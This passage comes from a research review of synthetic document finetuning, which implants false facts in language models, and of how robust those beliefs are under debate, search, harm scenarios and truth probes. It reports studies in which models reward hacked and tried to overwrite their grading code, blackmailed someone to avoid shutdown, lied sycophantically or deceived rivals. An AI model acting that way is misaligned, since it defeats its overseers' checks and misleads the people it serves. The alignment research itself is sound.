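In all of these tests, the fact is about something outside the model. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues instead trained models on claims about the models' own behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, against the intention of whoever set the task. One set of documents said that Claude always does this when it can, and the other said that Claude never does and aims to fulfil the user's intent. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.

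Hu and colleagues trained several pretrained Anthropic models on these documents and gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat. One task, for example, asked for a persuasive review of a phone, and the model counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. The prompt included only examples of good behaviour. The researchers also checked the notes the models wrote before answering for reasoning about how to maximise reward. The table gives the results for XL, the largest model in one series, and for a separate Haiku model.

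| Share of responses with | Model | Before training | After "always hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning | XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning | Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets of documents used words related to reward hacking about equally often, but one set raised the rate of reward hacking and the other lowered it. The content of the claims therefore affected behaviour, not just the topic's salience. Salience may still explain part of the change in reasoning, since even the "never hacks" documents made XL reason about reward more often. Some of those documents discussed maximising reward to explain that following the user's intent is the best way to do it.

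The pattern didn't hold for every model. The "always hacks" documents didn't increase reward hacking in the second-largest model of the series, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The "never hacks" documents didn't reduce it in the smallest model, which often went off task. Some of the judge's criteria were also vague, such as whether a description used overly pretentious language, so an honest attempt could count as a hack.

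The effects extended to more serious behaviour, though rarely. After further training that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model given the "always hacks" documents tried to overwrite its grading code in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for the model without them. More realistic assistant training removed this increase but left some smaller effects, including slightly more reward hacking on the original tasks. Some of these smaller differences may be due to chance.

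### Why a change in conduct may not be a change in belief

Hu and colleagues measured only the models' behavior. The models may have come to believe that Claude cheats and then acted on that belief, but other explanations also fit the results.

Believing that one tends to cheat doesn't by itself give one a reason to cheat. Someone who learns that most of their colleagues inflate their expenses may believe it and still file honest claims. The belief affects conduct only when combined with a motive, such as wanting money or wanting to fit in. The documents described an assistant driven to maximise reward, so they could have changed the models' goals as well as their beliefs. They could also have given the models a character to imitate. A network trained to predict text can learn how "Claude" behaves in documents and behave the same way when it writes as Claude, much as it could continue a story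 about a thief.

Later work at Anthropic supports this last explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop models from choosing unethical actions in invented scenarios, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained a pretrained model on about 14 million tokens of stories about an AI behaving well, then on ordinary conversations. It misbehaved considerably less than a model trained on the conversations alone. The stories were clearly fictional, so the model could learn from them without believing the events had happened. In a larger experiment, training on both stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

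The same process might work in the other direction. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the possibility of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which models trained on depictions of misaligned AI learn to behave like that AI. This could happen whether the model treats those depictions as reports, predictions or fiction.

Kutasov and colleagues also asked whether a model might memorise the constitution without absorbing it. Among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave more suitable answers to open questions and did better on the blackmail test. They take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the content. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could improve both recall and conduct without one causing the other. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude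 thinks and what they themselves think, which would be odd if they had simply accepted that the description applied to them.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a Claude model on documents stating that Claude reward hacks, and another copy on the same documents with the name of a different company's model. Both sets of documents would mention cheating by an AI equally often, but only the first would be about the model being trained. If both copies' behavior changed by the same amount, imitation would be the more likely cause. If only the first copy's behavior changed, and it also described itself as a reward hacker in answers to unrelated questions, that would be much stronger evidence that a belief about itself was involved.

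## Does the belief survive doubt, argument and contrary evidence?

A model that uses an implanted fact in its work may still abandon that fact as soon as someone questions it. Slocum and colleagues therefore put their models under increasing pressure, from a general warning to a long argument. They mostly reused the open-ended questions and the judge from their direct tests, so they could compare a model's implanted belief rate with and without the pressure.

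### A warning about false training

The mildest pressure is a system prompt that begins "You were just finetuned on something false". It tells the model to rely on common sense and first principles, and to give its actual beliefs instead of repeating its training, but it doesn't identify the false claim.

When the researchers added this warning and asked about the Kansas abortion vote, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The model with the persuasive system prompt answered that voters had defeated it. The mechanistically edited model gave the same answer, after it wrote that it wasn't bound by any finetuning.

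Across all the facts, the warning lowered the implanted belief rate only slightly in the SDF models but a great deal in the prompted models. The edited models also failed this test, but they had often not adopted the whole story to begin with, so the warning had less to undo.

The comparison favours SDF in one respect. A prompted model has the suspicious claim in its prompt, so a warning about falsehoods is an obvious reason to discount it. An SDF model would have to identify which of its many beliefs came from finetuning.

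The researchers also varied how much the warning disclosed. In one version, they only asked the model to scrutinise its knowledge. In another, they added that some of the model's recent answers had supported a false belief, and in a third they told it about the finetuning. Fuller disclosure lowered the SDF models' rate slightly and the prompted models' rate substantially. Whether the warning came from the system prompt or the user made little difference. Even pasting an article about SDF into the system prompt didn't weaken the SDF models' belief.

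### Finding the error in a text

In the next test, the researchers first obtain an answer that asserts the implanted fact. They then tell the model that this particular answer contains false beliefs, and ask it to identify them and answer the original question again.

SDF models usually failed to find the falsehood unless it was egregious, in which case the implanted belief rate fell substantially. With the Kansas story, the SDF model objected only to a detail, while the prompted model identified the central claim as false and gave the real result.

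In some cases, models were more likely to reject the fact when told that another model had written the passage than when told that they had written it themselves. The evidence about cakes or gravity is the same either way, so some of the difference may come from a tendency to avoid contradicting themselves rather than from belief in the fact.

In a related test, the researchers looked for facts about the world that contradict the implanted one and challenged the model to explain the conflict. SDF models generally kept and defended the implanted fact, often with vague phrases such as "this requires a nuanced understanding of". The implanted fact is robust in the sense that the model doesn't abandon it, but these answers are poor evidence that the model has integrated the fact with its other knowledge, since a model that had done so should be able to explain how they fit together.

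### Four rounds of debate

In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet spends four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to persuade the tested model that the fact is false. Prompted models often gave up the fact. SDF models mostly kept it, except for some egregious falsehoods, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude 4 Sonnet by citing details from the universe context.

In the Kansas debate, the opponent objected that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to bring a six-week abortion ban into force at once. The SDF model agreed that the margin was narrow, but replied that high rural turnout had carried the vote and that the ban already existed but the courts had blocked it. Two rounds later, the model praised the opponent's "meticulous analysis" but still described the amendment as having passed.

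The opponent's argument was fairly weak. A ballot amendment in Kansas needs only a simple majority, so a narrow win can change the law as much as a landslide. The opponent never said that voters had rejected the amendment, and by its last message it was discussing how the "passage" might influence other states. It also missed a plain error in the false story, which places much of the suburban opposition in Camden County, though Kansas has no county of that name. Anyone who believed the story could reasonably have held out against these objections. How hard a debate tests a belief depends on how well the opponent argues, and one transcript can't show how strong the arguments usually were.

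The prompted model's concession in the same debate is also hard to interpret. It apologised, thanked the opponent for holding it accountable and called its account problematic. But it never said the amendment had failed, even though a model with the same system prompt gave the correct result in the critique test. It seems to have been giving way to an insistent user more than correcting a mistake.

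A vague apology that endorses neither the implanted fact nor the true one can be scored as ambiguous and excluded from the implanted belief rate. Researchers should therefore also report how often a model stops defending the implanted fact without stating the true one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The study gave models wrong beliefs to see whether debate would correct them, because they would otherwise have had few errors to correct. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was right about 85% of the time before debate. The study reports that weaker models didn't correct their judgments as humans did. If debate seldom corrects a model on any subject, surviving debate doesn't distinguish its implanted facts from its other beliefs.

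### When a wrong answer would do harm

The tests so far ask the model to reconsider. Slocum and colleagues' harm scenarios instead give a model that is only pretending to believe the implanted fact a reason to stop. A model that sincerely accepts a false safety claim should still give the dangerous advice, because it believes the advice is safe. For subtle falsehoods and pre-cutoff events, the SDF models kept to the implanted fact much more often than the model told to pretend.

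A separate experiment with a more dangerous claim did not reproduce this contrast. The experimenter finetuned Llama 3.3 70B for three passes on 10,000 documents stating that bleach is an effective sports drink because it replaces electrolytes. The test questions came from imaginary users who clearly planned to drink undiluted bleach. None of the versions went along with the plan often, and the highest rate, about 20%, came from a model instructed to pretend.

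The finetuned model had also done poorly on open questions about bleach, so it had probably not learned the claim well enough for a fair test of SDF. The result is more informative about the method, because Llama stopped pretending only when the harm was very obvious. It played along if the user's intention was unclear or the bleach was diluted.

Some models will also do harm when playing a role. The same experimenter gave R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a scenario written for Claude and marked as fiction. R1 noted in its reasoning that the setting was fictional and still produced the harmful answer. Researchers who use a harm test therefore need to check that each model they test avoids harm even when it is playing a role.

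One suggested improvement is to implant a fact that is dangerous only in combination with something else. For example, a model that believed uranium was lighter than air might approve of jumping off a building on a uranium surfboard. The training documents could then state the claim without mentioning anything dangerous, which might make consistent documents easier to generate.

### Thinking for longer

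A model might also abandon a false belief if it reasons for longer. Slocum and colleagues tested this on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. They implanted six facts: the cake story and the "ignore below" comment (egregious), Roman concrete and a claim about how fast Antarctic bedrock would rise after the ice sheet collapsed (subtle), and the Kansas vote and the FDA committee's vote on Relyvrio (pre-cutoff). They then lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways.

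- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thinking.
- They asked for increasingly deep and rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They told the model to think aloud for anything from five seconds to a full working day.
- They set an exact number of reasoning tokens, cutting off longer reasoning and suppressing the token that would have ended shorter reasoning.

In every case, the researchers told the model to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other facts. None of the four methods consistently lowered the implanted belief rate, including when the model saw both universe contexts and had to choose between them. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens (roughly 900 English words) because beyond that the model only repeated itself.

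Slocum and colleagues give an example trace of nearly 1,000 tokens in which the model considered oven temperatures of both 350°F and 450°F. It acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Reversals were rare, with a trace beginning on one side and ending on the other in 10% of cases or fewer. When the model did switch, it usually moved to the truth if the implanted fact was an egregious falsehood, but away from the truth if the implanted fact was more plausible. Extra thought could therefore also strengthen a false belief.

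These results may mean the belief is firm. The model had room to look for a contradiction and was explicitly told to do so, and when it did recall the true temperature, it rejected it. But the results may also mean that the model rarely questions any of its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues suspect that reasoning training does little to reward such questioning. A model can learn to solve mathematics problems, for instance, without doubting the facts in the question.

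The second reading has some independent support. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on questions that presuppose a claim to varying degrees. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 2% to 11% on average. When the questions strongly presupposed a false claim, models with reasoning still failed to challenge it in 37% to 70% of cases. The models tended to use their reasoning to gather arguments for the claim, whether it was true or false.

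The study also examined 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, the model from the SDF experiment, supported false claims that nobody had implanted. In 57% of these answers, the models expressed uncertainty while reasoning. Qwen may therefore reason at length and keep its first answer on most claims, so the SDF result doesn't require an unusually firm belief.

There is little evidence yet from stronger reasoning models. Sutradhar and Roger ran their tests with reasoning switched on, but mainly on Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family. In one test, the user twice told the model it was wrong, and a fact counted as surviving only if the model asserted it at the start and after both objections. Facts implanted by SDF survived more often than facts supplied in a marked slot of the prompt. In another test, the user's question presupposed the truth. If the implanted fact placed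 New York City in the Himalayas, for example, the user might ask which ferries have the best views of its skyline. SDF also did best on this test, in every plausibility category.

Future models could behave differently. Slocum and colleagues note that developers may train models to question their beliefs to improve their judgement. But they also say that questioning firmly held facts may be useful too rarely for training to encourage it.

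### Contrary documents and the control

Arguments had little effect on the SDF models, but documents had a large one. In the strongest test, the researchers set the model up as an agent with a web search tool and asked it an open-ended question about the implanted fact. They wrote the start of its response, including a search that returned the universe context for the reference fact, and let the model finish the answer. This substantially lowered the implanted belief rate.

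The drop seems to reflect how strongly search results sway these models in general, rather than a special weakness of implanted facts. The researchers ran the same test on the unedited model, but made the search return the false universe context. The unedited model often adopted the false story, even though it had learned the true facts. For most kinds of fact, false documents moved it towards the falsehood about as far as true documents moved the SDF models towards the truth.

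Suppose an SDF model gives 450°F odds of 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. It then reads a page recommending 350°F that is 50 times as likely to turn up if 350°F is the real standard than if 450°F is. Its odds for 450°F should fall to 19 to 50, or about 28%. An unedited control model that was equally sure of 350°F should also fall to 28% confidence in 350°F after reading an equally convincing page in favour of 450°F. Two models that hold their facts equally firmly and weigh evidence well should therefore shift by the same amount.

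But the result would probably be the same if both models simply repeated the last document they read. This is hard to rule out because the search returns the same universe context that the judge uses for grading. The judge could count a model as agreeing with the page when the model only summarises it without accepting it. Researchers could instead ask about a consequence that the page doesn't mention, or ask the model whether it finds the page credible.

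The same universe context had the least effect when presented in a system prompt and the most when presented as a search result. When a user supplied it, the effect grew with the user's apparent confidence and authority. However it was presented, it changed the answers far more than a warning or an argument did.

Contrary evidence is a practical problem for anyone who wants an agent to act on an implanted fact. An agent trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F could, with real web access, find the correct temperature in the first recipe it opened. It would presumably return to 450°F in a new conversation because its weights would be unchanged, but it might already have completed the task using the correct temperature. Slocum and colleagues recommend keeping such models away from detailed contrary evidence.

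### Firm, stubborn or merely agreeable?

Whether a model should give up a fact depends on what it has just learned. If users ask "Are you sure?" 1.5 times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right, that question alone should lower the 95% in the example above only to about 93%, and the model should keep its answer. After the recipe page, it should probably change its answer. Testing at several levels of pressure, rather than one, can therefore distinguish a reasonable model from a stubborn or agreeable one.

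| Kind of model | After a bare objection | After a poor argument | After strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Keeps the fact | Keeps the fact | Gives it up |
| Stubborn | Keeps the fact | Keeps the fact | Keeps the fact |
| Agreeable | Gives it up | Gives it up | Gives it up |

The SDF models come closest to the top row, since they mostly kept plausible facts when challenged and often gave them up after a search. However, a model that ignores arguments and copies documents would produce the same pattern. To tell these apart, researchers could vary the quality of the page the search returns as well as its apparent authority. A page that contradicts itself should change a reasonable model's answer less often than a careful one.

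A model can hold out against argument without believing what it says. Training on forty thousand documents about one fact gives it many supporting details, which it may simply repeat whenever someone objects. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the SDF model maintained much more often than the original model that exploiting flaws in a task's grading is acceptable, when tested under an adversarial system prompt, in self-critique and in debate. If it had really held this view, learning to exploit such flaws should have done little to make it misbehave elsewhere. Instead, it became more misaligned after learning to exploit them than models without the SDF training did. This view was a value judgement that conflicted with an existing association, so the result may not carry over to facts about cakes or elections.

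Tests of whether implanted facts survive challenge lack a baseline for how well the same model's knowledge from ordinary training withstands it. That knowledge can be fragile. Xu and colleagues found that misleading context overturned most of the answers a Qwen3 model had consistently gotten right.

Models also differ widely in how well their knowledge survives argument. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) had models discuss facts with three attackers who argued for a false answer. Two of the six models, GPT-OSS-120B and HY3, knew 85% of the facts beforehand. GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer on 80% of the facts it had known, and HY3 on 25%. An implanted fact that survived half of such discussions would therefore be more robust than usual for a known fact in GPT-OSS-120B, but less robust than usual in HY3.

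The comparison facts should also be of the same kind as the implanted one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that whether a belief varies with context probably depends mostly on its content, not on where it came from. The Kansas story should therefore be compared with other state votes, and the cake temperature with other cooking figures. Before any pressure begins, the model should recall the comparison facts as reliably as the implanted one.

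Suppose an SDF model keeps the Kansas story in 70% of debates. If it keeps real election results in 72%, the implanted fact is about as robust as its ordinary knowledge, but if it keeps them in 98%, the implanted fact is much weaker. If it keeps them in only 40%, finetuning has probably made the model resist correction about Kansas. For a fair comparison, the opponent would need invented evidence against the real results that is as convincing as the real evidence it can use against the Kansas story. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with objections that offer no evidence, to see how much of the yielding came from the model's tendency to agree.

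## Do the model's internal activations treat the fact as true?

A model's behaviour alone can't show whether its activations represent the implanted 450°F claim as true. Slocum and colleagues tested this with truth probes, which classify activations, and Sutradhar and Roger later used a tool that turns activations into words.

### How a truth probe works

To train a probe, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false. For each statement they save the activation vector h at one layer, usually at the last token, where it can draw on the whole statement. In Llama 3.1 8B, h has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

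p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w form a direction in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far h lies along it. If p is above 0.5, the probe labels the statement true.

Logistic regression can find w by adjusting the weights in small steps to raise the probability of the correct labels. A simpler way is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then w = (2, 0), and b = −4 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. For a new statement with h = (2.5, 4), w·h + b = 5 − 4 = 1, so p is about 0.73 and the probe labels it true.

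*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose the statements also vary in topic, and the direction for topic partly overlaps with the direction for truth. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel out the influence of topic, which separates the training statements well. The difference of means doesn't make this adjustment.

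In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that a network trained to predict text learns a truth direction because it helps with prediction, since true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. They trained a one-layer model on text with this pattern. It quickly memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line. If large models learn truth directions in the same way, SDF documents may be well suited to making a false fact look true, because they surround it with confident and mostly ordinary claims.

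### What else could a probe detect?

A probe learns to predict labels, so it can succeed by detecting anything that accompanies truth in its training statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, for example, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier probe, a small neural network rather than a single weighted sum, for a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights. Reading the model's last layer, the probe correctly classified 82.6% of scientific statements after training on other subjects. On negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was right only 40.8% of the time, worse than guessing. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 52.6% after the researchers added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

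They had no more success with a method that needs no labels. Contrast-Consistent Search trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that detects truth would make both terms small, but so would one that detects the word "not". If p is 1 for every statement without "not" and 0 for every statement with it, both terms are zero. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes mostly learned this shortcut, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

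More varied training data would fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it could remove every such shortcut. Researchers can only train probes on statements they can label with confidence, so a probe may still be detecting common opinion. Forty thousand documents implant the 450°F claim by presenting that temperature as what bakers everywhere recommend, so a probe that detected common opinion would label the claim true even if the model represented it as a popular mistake.

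Marks and Tegmark ruled out some of the alternatives for the LLaMA-2 models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words, even though the two sets share almost no subject matter. The probes also weren't just detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns the highest probability to France, so false negated statements about cities tend to be more probable than true ones. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets like this one. But Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their results can't separate truth from common belief.

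Whether a probe classifies an implanted fact as true could also depend on the layer, the subject and the prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified such statements almost perfectly but misclassified nearly all of their negations. In the middle layers, they no longer had this problem. Probes could detect whether arithmetic was correct only in later layers, and telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the direction the probes found.

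### Steering along the probe's direction

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark changed a model's activations. They gave the model a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", followed by "This statement is:", and measured the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. They then added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled to move the probe's output for an average false statement to its output for an average true one.

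Suppose the difference in probability is +0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and adding the direction raises the figure for false statements to +0.56. That is a change of 1.36 out of the original gap of 1.6, an effect of 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model treats false statements as TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

| Probe's training text | Method | 13B model: false to true | 13B model: true to false | 70B model: false to true | 70B model: true to false |
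|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the two methods classified these statements about equally well, but the difference of means was far more effective for steering. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses a direction. The direction in the last row, learned from text that makes no factual claims, also changed the model's answers considerably. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones. If so, even successful steering doesn't prove that a direction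 represents truth, unless the test statements separate truth from probability.

### The standard probe on implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on layer 35 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 200 items built from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts descriptions of real things into 14 categories. In each item, a user describes something, such as a Colombian airline, and offers two categories. The assistant's reply names either the right category, which makes the item true, or the wrong one, which makes it false. The researchers checked that the probe also worked on Marks and Tegmark's statements.

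They then applied the probe to 40 two-option questions about each implanted fact. Each question produced two statements, one with the reference fact as the answer and one with the implanted fact. The implanted belief rate is the share of questions for which the probe labelled the implanted statement true and the reference statement false. If it gave both statements the same label, the question counted against the implanted fact, whereas the tests with a judge exclude ambiguous answers.

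The unedited model's rate is a better baseline than 25%, which assumes that the two verdicts are independent coin flips. They may not be independent, because the two statements share a question and differ only in the answer. A probe that guessed but always gave opposite verdicts would score 50%, so a rate of 60% would be much less impressive than it seems next to 25%.

Both SDF and the persuasive system prompt produced high rates in most categories, but not for the most egregious falsehoods. In these models, the probe usually labelled the implanted fact true and the reference fact false. This fits the behavioural results for SDF but is surprising for prompting, because the prompted models readily gave up the same facts when challenged. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false training, the probe's rate also fell more for the prompted models than for the SDF models.

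When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice items with short conversations, the rates for prompting and SDF were more moderate, but the unedited model's rate was high. That model had no implanted facts, so the probe probably works less well on conversations.

The probe may detect which answer is expected in context, which could explain the results for the prompted models. In the DBpedia14 items, the true answer is also the one a helpful assistant should give, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then trained a truth probe only on conversations with allies.

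The study measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the true bit.

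A system prompt that insists on 450°F likewise makes the expected answer differ from the true one. If the standard probe detects the expected answer, it will label 450°F true whether or not the model represents it as true. The same could happen in an SDF model if finetuning has taught it which answer to give. Jayabahu's game is far simpler than a question about cakes, though, and nobody has shown that the probe detected the expected answer in the experiments with implanted facts. Researchers could check by adding items to the probe's training data in which a prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, and labelling those items by what is true.

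When two methods of implanting a fact get different probe scores, part of the difference could come from the probes. Slocum and colleagues trained the standard probe on activations from the edited model, so the prompted and SDF models can have different probes. Jayabahu tested 14 system prompts on one Llama model with unchanged weights. Scores on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when he trained a new probe for each prompt, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 when he used one fixed probe for all of them. Reporting results for both a fixed and a retrained probe would show how much of the difference between methods comes from the probes.

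### The adversarial probe

The standard probe tests whether the model's activations for implanted facts are more like those for true statements than false ones. Implanted facts could pass this test and still differ from ordinary knowledge in some other way, so Slocum and colleagues also trained an adversarial probe. Its training data include implanted facts labelled by whether they are actually true, so that it can pick up any direction in the activations that distinguishes them from ordinary knowledge.

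They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 documents per fact, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a linear probe on layer 15 with 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, then repeated this for each fact. Success on the training facts would mean little, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 points.

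Because true facts were also implanted through synthetic documents, a probe can't identify the false facts just by detecting that they came from synthetic documents. It has to separate synthetic documents about true facts from those about false ones.

The probe exposed most of the false facts implanted with SDF, but none of the post-cutoff events and only two of the five pre-cutoff events. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probe could use traces of synthetic training and did better on the pre-cutoff events. Two of the five still often passed as true, as did all the post-cutoff events. SDF evidently leaves traces that a probe can find, but not enough to expose every false fact.

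Slocum and colleagues describe the facts that escaped detection as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, meaning that no direction separates them. Their experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that a probe trained on the other 59 facts didn't find such a direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth failed to detect sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on each of them. A probe trained on more implanted facts might similarly detect some of those missed here, as might a probe on another layer or a nonlinear classifier.

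The result for post-cutoff events is also less remarkable than it sounds, because the model never learned what really happened. The probe could detect the implanted story only through its implausibility or through traces of the finetuning. Its failure shows that these cues weren't enough, but not that SDF has overcome contrary knowledge. The three pre-cutoff events that the probe missed are better evidence of that, because the model had presumably read about what really happened.

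An adversarial probe that exposes an implanted fact as false doesn't establish that the model disbelieves it either. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't what he believes. In the same way, a probe could classify a fact as false from some side effect of training while the model treats it as true. Slocum and colleagues add that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF might notice those side effects and become suspicious.

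The set-up may also have affected the result. The researchers implanted 40 facts at once in a small model and left out the ordinary web text that normally makes implanted facts less salient. A single fact implanted in the 70B model might be easier or harder to expose.

### What the adversarial probe relies on

Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the adversarial probe was detecting. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, which researchers identify by reading the passages that activate each feature most. The team trained a difference-of-means probe on all 60 facts, calculated its dot product with each feature, and examined the 20 features with the largest values. In the table, a positive score means the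 feature points towards "true".

| What activates the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unproven conditions | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical physics, such as a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light | −0.26 |
| Things that are normal or typical, especially in statistics | +0.34 |
| Classification labels, especially "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
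| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 |

One would expect to find the features for false claims in any truth probe. The feature for hypothetical physics is more interesting, because it suggests the model may represent some implanted facts as what-if scenarios. That would be closer to entertaining a claim than to believing it, and might explain why a model can use a fact in calculations but reject it in a critique.

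The features for normal and cautious things probably reflect the many expressions of surprise in SDF documents. Slocum and colleagues suspect the probe relies on these expressions. If so, the implanted true facts are an incomplete control, because documents about true facts are less likely to express surprise. Rewriting the documents about false facts in a plainer tone and retraining the probe would show how much of its success depends on tone.

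These interpretations are tentative because the researchers assigned the labels by hand, and the passages that activate a feature don't always have one clear theme. The scores are also modest. If the probe and the features have length 1, a score of 0.36 means the feature accounts for about 13% of the probe's squared length. A feature can also point in a similar direction to the probe without being active when the model reads about cakes.

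### Reading activations as words

Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final decoding step directly to an earlier layer's activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens first translates the activation into the final layer's coordinates.

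To make this translation for layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the activation h at that layer changes the final activations at the same token and every later one. For each pair of positions this gives a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They averaged these over positions and about a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The lens then computes softmax(W_U · norm(J·h)). W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token, norm is the rescaling it applies beforehand, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average removes whatever is specific to one prompt, leaving the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write.

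Sutradhar and Roger searched the lens's output for words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". Their list had 15 English words, plus 35 Chinese ones because activations in Qwen3-8B often decode into Chinese. At each token and layer, they counted how many of the lens's top ten words were on the list, then averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28. A high average suggests that the model represents something as false, even if this doesn't show in its output.

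They applied this to the original model, SDF models, and the prompt-tag model, which they had trained to accept any fact placed in a marked slot of the prompt. The table gives the average count just after each model read a fact in that slot, before it wrote anything.

| Model | Fact in the slot | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
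| SDF | The false fact implanted in it | 0.006 |
| SDF | False facts implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-tag | False, not seen in training | 0.013 |
| Prompt-tag | True | 0.010 |

The SDF results are the most persuasive. Each model's activations barely responded to its own implanted fact but still responded to other falsehoods, though less strongly than the original model's did. A general loss of sensitivity to falsehoods can't explain that difference.

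The low count for the prompt-tag model is harder to interpret, because the model may have come to believe whatever appears in the slot, or it may have learned not to react to it. Sutradhar and Roger also gave the models ordinary false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. When the statement was in the system prompt but outside the slot, the count was 1.74 for the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 for the models trained to accept facts from the prompt. Inside the slot, it was 1.46 for the original model and at most 0.01 for the trained ones. Training therefore reduced falsity words in general and almost eliminated them inside the slot.

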